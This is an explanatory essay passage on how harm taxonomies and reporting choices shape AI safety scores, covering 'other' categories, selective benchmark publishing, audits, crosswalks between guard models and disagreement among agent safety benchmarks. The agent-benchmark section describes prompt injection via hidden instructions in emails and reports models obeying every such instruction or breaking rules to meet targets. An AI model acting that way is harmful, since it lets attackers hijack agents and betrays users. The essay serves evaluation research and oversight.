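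The written explanations were often no more helpful. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) covers 131 million decisions from ten days in November 2023, including those of shops and app stores. In 99.8% of cases, the platform cited its own terms of service rather than the law. When Facebook cited its terms, it always gave the same ground, a violation of "sections 3.2", which would tell users very little about why their posts had disappeared.

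Some of this vagueness has practical causes. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its decisions, always "other", and said it had not finished mapping its rules to the EU's list. Trujillo and colleagues also note that the platforms had only a few months to adapt after a public consultation on the database's design.

The list may encourage vague answers too. It now has 17 categories, including one for any other violation of a platform's terms. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the subcategories of this catch-all include age restrictions and banned goods, which other categories also cover. Anything a platform's terms prohibit is by definition a violation of those terms, so a platform can choose the catch-all every time and still answer truthfully.

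Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 sort the written rules of 31 online services into the 17 categories. The model chose the catch-all most often, for 21% of its labels, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because a human reader who checked a sample agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels. The overlap between the categories is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out self-interest by the platforms, since a vague label may be safer for a company worried about enforcement.

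The database doesn't give platforms a safety score, so these labels didn't improve anyone's score. But the audits show that organizations rely heavily on a vague category when a shared list offers one. If the clinic's report had an "other" category, the board would need to know what was in it before trusting a 3% rate for medical advice.

### What AI developers choose to publish

AI developers have also been selective about which safety results they publish. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that developers generally reported results for a "relatively narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety benchmarks". They cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

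Kaiyom and colleagues checked which of 24 models had public results on five well-known safety tests, from either the model's developer or the test's creators. Only eight models had a current result on any of the five, and none had results on all of them. Four had a current result on BBQ, which tests for social bias. Newer models sometimes had fewer results than older ones. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had three and GPT-4o had none.

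A developer that chooses its own tests can leave out a type of harm, just as the clinic could drop medical advice. A result may be missing because somebody hid a bad one, but the developer may also have used a private test for the same harm, or the test's creators may not yet have tested a new model. These gaps show that selective reporting was easy in 2024, but not why any particular result was missing.

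Developers have not become much more open since then, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and business practices. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, compared with 58 the year before.

That comparison also shows how a list affects a score. The researchers added indicators, raised the standard for several others, and scored four companies for the first time. Some of the fall may come from these changes to the index, just as the clinic's rate would change if the manager edited its list. A score of 40 is still low, and it matters here because outsiders can't spot a missing category if they don't know what a company tested.

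### Motive, opportunity and proof

No published case seems to show a deployer dropping a category of AI harm, narrowing a definition, or deleting a generated category to improve its safety score.

A vendor that can report 3.3% will probably sell more assistants than one that has to report 10%, so vendors have a motive to choose a flattering list. They also have the opportunity, because Microsoft Foundry customers can remove an awkward entry from the generated list before getting any results.

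Lists of harms do shrink. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, and the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guide to AI risks. But there is no sign that test scores influenced either decision, so neither is an example of shortening a list to make a product score better.

The lack of proven cases is only slightly reassuring, because deployers rarely publish their lists and people outside the company can't see when a manager strikes a category from a draft. Employees who saw the earlier version would be best placed to report it.

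### Publishing the list and the reasons behind it

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. In it, the company admits that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

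Anthropic says a safety test should measure whether a model's reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The test can include requests from people who mean no harm, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. This standard is useful for judging a narrow definition of harm. If the clinic counted only replies to malicious requests, it would exclude nearly every patient who asks a medical question, even though a wrong answer could hurt them.

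Advice like this helps people who want an honest test, but it won't stop someone who wants a flattering one. To prevent flattering tests, outsiders need to see what the organization did.

One remedy is to publish the list and every change to it. Anthropic does something similar for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. It posts each version with a marked-up copy that shows the edits. Three new versions took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026, and even a careful reader would struggle to track the changes without those copies.

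A record like this would show whether the clinic had dropped or merged categories, narrowed a definition or raised a pass mark, as long as the clinic also published its definitions and pass marks. It wouldn't show categories that were never on the list. If a model drafted the list, the clinic would have to publish that draft next to the final version for readers to see what was deleted.

Readers would still have to work out why a standard had changed. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. It keeps a public archive of past goals, so outsiders can check whether a goal has become easier. But the company redacts parts of the public version, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for why a goal changed.

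Organizations could also be required to explain what they leave out. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulating AI, argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Martino Lena's proposal that developers disclose their value judgments would have a similar effect.

The clinic's manager might write, "We don't test for medical advice because the assistant only books appointments." Anyone who read the patients' messages could see that this was a poor reason, because patients ask medical questions anyway. Written reasons are therefore most useful against missing categories, including those deleted from a draft. They would help less with a catch-all category, because a reviewer can misuse "other" one reply at a time without excluding anything from the list.

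### Private tests solve a different problem

Keeping AILuminate's prompts secret protects its scores from being inflated by models trained on the answers. It doesn't prevent the six changes in the table, because the clinic's manager could make all of them without seeing the prompts.

Private tests help guard against a flattering list only if an outsider controls both the list and the prompts, so that the clinic can't drop or redefine the medical advice category. If the clinic kept its own list and tests private, gaming would be harder to detect. A sensible compromise is to publish the categories, the definitions and a few example prompts, and keep the rest of the prompts secret.

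### What an outside auditor could catch

An outside auditor could catch all six changes, but only with enough access and freedom. An auditor hired only to check the clinic's arithmetic would correctly confirm that 10 violations in 300 cases is 3.3%. To find the missing category, the auditor would need to look for harms that aren't on the list. To catch misuse of "other", they would need to read the replies and label them again.

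Auditors can also compare two records of the same activity. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the EU database with the platforms' own periodic reports, using data from the second half of 2025, after the EU introduced a standard format for the reports. The table shows how many times four platforms said they had acted on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

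| Platform | Actions in the platform's report | Actions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.87 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |

The two records should roughly match. Some other platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, came much closer, but all eight that the researchers studied had problems complying with the EU's instructions. The data can't show whether the gaps came from mistakes, different ways of counting or something worse. A comparison like this helps identify where to ask questions, but someone with access to the company has to answer them.

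In the US, six large AI companies have promised to bring in outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
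- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. The deadlines don't settle whether an auditor may test for harms a company left off its list. An auditor who can only check a company against its own standards might catch a mislabeled result, but would probably miss a list written to flatter the product.

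Anthropic has gone further than the accord's deadlines require. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. With such access, an evaluator might see a draft list before anyone edits it, or hear from employees why a category was removed.

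Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But independence is hard to guarantee when evaluation is expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for these evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports doubts about the science and independence of outside evaluation.

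The clinic can't afford anything on this scale, but it could get some of the benefit cheaply. It could remove patients' names from 300 randomly chosen messages and ask a nurse from another practice to read them with the assistant's replies. Without seeing the clinic's list, the nurse would note anything that looked harmful. If the assistant gives 15 improper medical answers per 1,000 messages, as in the earlier example, the sample should contain four or five. The board could then ask why the list used to measure a 3.3% violation rate had no category for them.

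## Do separate lists make safety results impossible to compare?

Suppose the clinic keeps medical advice on its list and honestly reports a violation rate of 10%. Another clinic, using a different list, reports 4% for its own booking assistant. To compare the two rates, someone needs a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories on one list to those on the other.

Even a carefully written crosswalk can lose information. The table below converts the clinic's results to six categories that GovTech uses for harmful text: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct.

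| Clinic's category | Violations in 100 cases | Nearest GovTech category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | Self-harm, with two levels of severity | The clinic didn't record severity |
| Harassment | 2 | Insults, hate or physical violence | One category splits into three |
| Privacy | 3 | None | The results drop out |
| Medical advice | 30 | None | The results drop out |

Only the self-harm and harassment categories remain, with 7 violations in 200 cases. The clinic's violation rate falls from 10% to 3.5%, although the assistant gave the same replies and nobody was trying to make it look safer.

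Going from a detailed list to a broad one is easier than the reverse. If another organization counted insults and threats separately, the clinic could add the two counts together as harassment, as long as no reply appeared in both. But to divide its own harassment cases into three categories, the clinic would have to read the replies again.

Partial overlap is harder to notice because the names often match. GovTech's definition of hate follows Singapore's protected traits, which don't include sexuality, so abuse about a person's sexuality counts as an insult. If another organization's hate category includes sexuality, matching the two "hate" categories will look correct but misclassify that abuse.

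### Four companies' filters and one list

In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues tested 13 guard models on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They labeled the texts using GovTech's six categories. Most of the guards use other lists, so the researchers matched them to GovTech's by comparing the official definitions. The table shows how they matched three of GovTech's categories to filters from four companies.

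| RabakBench category | Microsoft | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hate | Hate | Hate speech | Hate; threatening hate |
| Insults | Hate | Insults | Harassment | Harassment |
| Physical violence | Violence | Violence | None | Violence; graphic violence; threatening harassment; threatening hate; violent illicit acts |

Microsoft's single hate category covers two of RabakBench's, so a "hate" flag could mean a racist remark or a text that calls someone stupid. OpenAI has the opposite problem, because five of its categories count toward violence and one of those also counts toward hate. Google has no category that matches violence. Its filter might still flag "I'll whack him" as harassment or dangerous content, but under the mapping between the lists, that flag would not count as detecting violence.

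The severity levels don't match either. RabakBench's Level 1 hate covers derogatory generalizations, and Level 2 covers calls for harm. OpenAI's threatening hate category matches Level 2 fairly well, but Amazon and Google each have one hate category for both levels. Chua and colleagues also left out categories that RabakBench lacks, including privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice. Doing the same for the clinic would remove two of its four categories.

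Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise. They therefore rely mainly on a simpler score, based on whether a guard flagged a text under any category that had a match. This score doesn't depend on whether an insult counts as hate, but a guard could do well on it by flagging everything. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so such a guard would have an F1 score of roughly 87%, while the best of the 13 guards averaged 82.3%.

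One guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, didn't need a crosswalk because the researchers gave it the six categories as its policy. It averaged 81.7%. A guard that can accept a new list can at least attempt the benchmark's own task, but the list also gives it information that guards with fixed categories never received.

### The same filters in two papers

GovTech also trained its own guard model for Singapore. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) compared it with commercial filters on RabakBench. Several of them had worked on RabakBench, and they used the same crosswalk for the four companies, so the two papers should report nearly the same category scores. The table gives F1 scores from both, with the LionGuard 2 paper's first.

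| Filter | Hate, Level 1 | Hate, Level 2 | Insults | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24.5% / 24.4% | 61.2% / 30.3% | 44.1% / 44.0% | blank / 65.2% |
| Amazon | 71.2% / 71.2% | 39.1% / 71.2% | 29.8% / 29.8% | 56.5% / 56.2% |
| Google | 56.1% / 56.0% | 33.4% / 56.0% | 40.7% / 40.7% | blank / blank |
| OpenAI | 43.0% / 48.5% | 19.6% / 5.6% | 50.5% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 57.9% |

The two papers mostly agree except on severe hate, where Microsoft ranks first in one and third in the other. In the RabakBench paper, Amazon and Google each have the same score at both levels of hate. Chua and colleagues therefore probably gave these filters credit for catching hate at either level, while Tan and colleagues counted only the severe texts. If so, a decision about severity that doesn't appear in the crosswalk changed which company looked best.

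Some comparisons in the table are still reasonable. Amazon, Google and OpenAI each have one category that fits insults fairly well, and the two papers give similar figures, so OpenAI probably detects more of what GovTech calls insults. Amazon and OpenAI are almost equal on violence. Microsoft's 44% for insults is harder to interpret because it comes from a flag that also covers hate.

An average across categories would be misleading because some filters have blanks where others have scores. A blank doesn't always mean the filter lacks the category. Tan and colleagues leave Microsoft's violence score blank, although their crosswalk includes a match for it and the other paper reports 65.2%.

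The choice of list may also affect which guard scores highest. On RabakBench's Singlish texts, LionGuard 2 came first of eight guards with a safe-or-unsafe score of 88.1%, and Llama Guard 3 came last with 55.2%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3 came first with 82.2% and LionGuard 2 came seventh with 70.5%. LionGuard 2 probably had an advantage on RabakBench because GovTech trained it on its own six categories, using labels from the same three language models that labeled RabakBench. But RabakBench is in Singlish and OpenAI's dataset is in English, so these scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the list and how much from the language.

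### Why renaming the categories wasn't enough

A more ambitious approach is to merge many datasets under one new list of categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets, including ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation dataset and records of AI agents at work.

The researchers began by matching categories with different names, such as "violence and physical harm" in one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. This produced 19 categories. They then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15. A user of the merged data can no longer measure discrimination separately from hate speech without going back to the conversations.

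Mo and colleagues decided against simply renaming the old labels to fit the new list because direct mapping "introduces mismatch and noise". Some of the datasets labeled conversations only as safe or unsafe, so they had no categories to rename. Even detailed labels can be incomplete under a new list. More than a third of the unsafe conversations in the finished collection fall into two or more categories, and a dataset without one of those categories couldn't have recorded it.

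The researchers relabeled everything in two stages:

1. Three language models from different companies independently judged each conversation and chose from the 15 categories. If all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories, the label stood. This settled 20,133 conversations.
2. People decided the other 12,327, using written definitions and examples from the original datasets.

Even with a shared list and instructions, three models did not fully agree on 38% of the conversations. Mo and colleagues call the collection human-annotated, but models alone labeled the other 62%. Three models can agree and still be wrong, so it would have been useful to have people check a sample of those labels too.

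Existing guards were much better at recognizing unsafe conversations than at naming the right category. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 69.9% for recognizing unsafe conversations but averaged 3.9% across the categories. After training on the merged data, it scored 68.8% on categories. Its original category score was probably low because the list was unfamiliar, as on Roblox's benchmark.

Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) ran into similar problems when they built *SalamahBench*, an Arabic benchmark, by mapping existing datasets to the 12 MLCommons categories. They put ten of the 14 categories in one dataset, X-Safety, under "Others" because X-Safety mixes kinds of harm with methods of attack such as role play. LinguaSafe graded severity, but they discarded the grades because *SalamahBench* recorded only whether a prompt was safe. A third dataset could give one prompt several labels,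 and they kept only the highest-scoring one.

They also dropped specialized advice from the MLCommons list because they didn't trust automated guards to judge whether a disclaimer was good enough. A chatbot could therefore do well on a benchmark that uses "ML Commons hazard categories" without being tested on medical advice. The researchers explain the omission clearly, but a buyer who sees only the name of the list would miss it.

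Like Mo and colleagues, they had people check the results. In one dataset, prompts that a guard model had labeled "politically sensitive topics" turned out to fit defamation, which no one could have worked out from the category names.

### Twelve models and four agent tests

If everyone used one list, would their tests agree? Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, compared the results of 12 models on four public benchmarks:

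- **AgentHarm** tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests.
- **AgentDojo** hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, such as emails, and checks whether the agent obeys them. This attack is called prompt injection.
- **InjecAgent** also tests prompt injection.
- **ODCV-Bench** tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

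The table shows the results for four of the models. Higher figures are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. To measure agreement across all four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1:

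W = 12S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of systems. Each system's rank total is the sum of its ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank total and the average total. If two tests rank three booking assistants in the same order, the rank totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and W is 1. If the second test reverses the order, every total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

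Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the agreement is no better than chance. The p-value of 0.94 means that random rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time.

The benchmarks measure different risks, and a model can be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at ignoring hidden instructions, so both results could be right. The tests also differ in their tools, environments and scoring methods, any of which could change a ranking. A disagreement between them therefore doesn't show that separate taxonomies are the cause.

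The figure is unreliable even as a measure of disagreement. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models tied at zero, so that test hardly ranks them. AgentHarm used only 50 tasks per model, so GPT-5.4's true rate, measured at 4%, could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Random error of that size would change the order of models with similar scores even if every benchmark measured the same thing.

The level of agreement also depends heavily on AgentDojo. Recalculated from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank, W is about 0.15 for all four benchmarks and 0.42 without AgentDojo. (A standard correction for ties raises these to about 0.19 and 0.57.) Three random rankings would average 0.33, so 0.42 still isn't strong agreement, and much of it comes from Grok placing last on all three remaining tests.

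Three leading models obeyed every hidden instruction on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent, and the AgentDojo result is surprising enough to need checking. Li and colleagues explain it by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including malicious ones, and they found similar rankings across four of AgentDojo's five settings. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus a security score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would reverse the AgentDojo ranking, and agreement between the settings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

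If the figures are correct, the two prompt-injection tests are the most relevant part of the study. They share a category name, and both use fixed rules to check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, yet they give opposite impressions of the same models. A buyer told only that a vendor had "tested for prompt injection" would therefore learn very little about how well its model resists such attacks.

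### Do custom lists make the problem worse?

Abdelnasser and colleagues argue that custom definitions make it harder to compare models and reproduce results. Someone who favors organization-specific lists could reply that public lists already differ from one another, so a few more won't matter much.

Separate lists do make safety results hard to compare. Microsoft and OpenAI divide up hate differently, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that five benchmarks ranked models very differently on privacy even though their categories came from similar sources. AIR 2024 put many organizations' policies under one set of names, which made their prohibitions easier to compare but not their test results.

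The second half is weaker, because custom lists add two problems. One is the number of crosswalks needed. Comparing every pair among five public lists takes ten crosswalks, but if 1,000 deployers each wrote their own list, it would take 499,500. They could cut this to 1,000 by each mapping their list to the same public one, but every comparison would then lose whatever the public list leaves out.

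The other problem is secrecy. Chua and colleagues could write their crosswalk only because the companies publish their definitions, which deployers rarely do.

A common minimum list with local additions would help if organizations reported results for the minimum categories separately. The two clinics could then compare privacy results without arguing about medical advice, but they would still need the same definitions, test messages and scoring. In Mo and colleagues' study, one guard was trained on seven of the nine merged datasets. It averaged 70.5% across the categories on new examples from those seven, but only 19.2% on the other two, even though the 15 categories were the same. The guard may have performed worse on a different style of conversation, and some harms may have been rare in the other two datasets, but sharing the list wasn't enough to make the scores interchangeable.

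Stored replies are more useful than a crosswalk, because with a crosswalk the clinic can only rearrange counts that someone else has already made. If both clinics keep their assistants' replies, someone can reclassify them using either list. Privacy rules may prevent the clinics from sharing real patients' messages, in which case they would have to use invented ones.

### An experiment that could settle it

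Researchers could isolate the effect of the lists by keeping everything else the same. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did something similar when they scored one set of stored answers with several benchmarks' methods. A test of separate lists could work like this:

1. **Collect the replies once.** Ten assistants answer the same 1,000 messages, and the researchers store all 10,000 replies.
2. **Score them under separate lists.** The researchers take six lists, some public and some from deployers, and apply each one exactly as written. The same judge model scores every reply, and people check a sample.
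3. **Add a shared core.** Each list now uses the same definitions of a few harms, such as self-harm and privacy, and keeps its other categories. The same judge scores the same replies again.
4. **Compare the results.** For each round, the researchers rank the assistants by overall violation rate and calculate W across the six lists. They also record the rates themselves, because two lists could produce the same order but give the best assistant 3% and 30%.
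5. **Measure the background noise.** A second judge scores the replies under the same lists. This shows how much the results change when the lists don't.

If the six rankings agree in the first round, separate lists do less damage than their critics fear. If they agree only after the researchers add the core, that would be good evidence of a common minimum. If they disagree in both rounds because the local categories outweigh the core in the total, organizations should report the core separately. If changing the judge matters as much as changing the list, standardizing the categories won't help much until the scoring improves.

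A second version should let each organization write its own messages for the core categories, as most would in practice. If the rankings agree when the messages are shared but not when each organization writes its own, a common minimum would need to include the tests as well as the definitions.

The clinic can choose between two vendors without waiting for any of this. It can send the same 400 messages to both assistants and have the same people score the replies using its own list. The results would show which assistant did better on the harms the clinic tested, but they would be much less useful to a bank considering the same two vendors.
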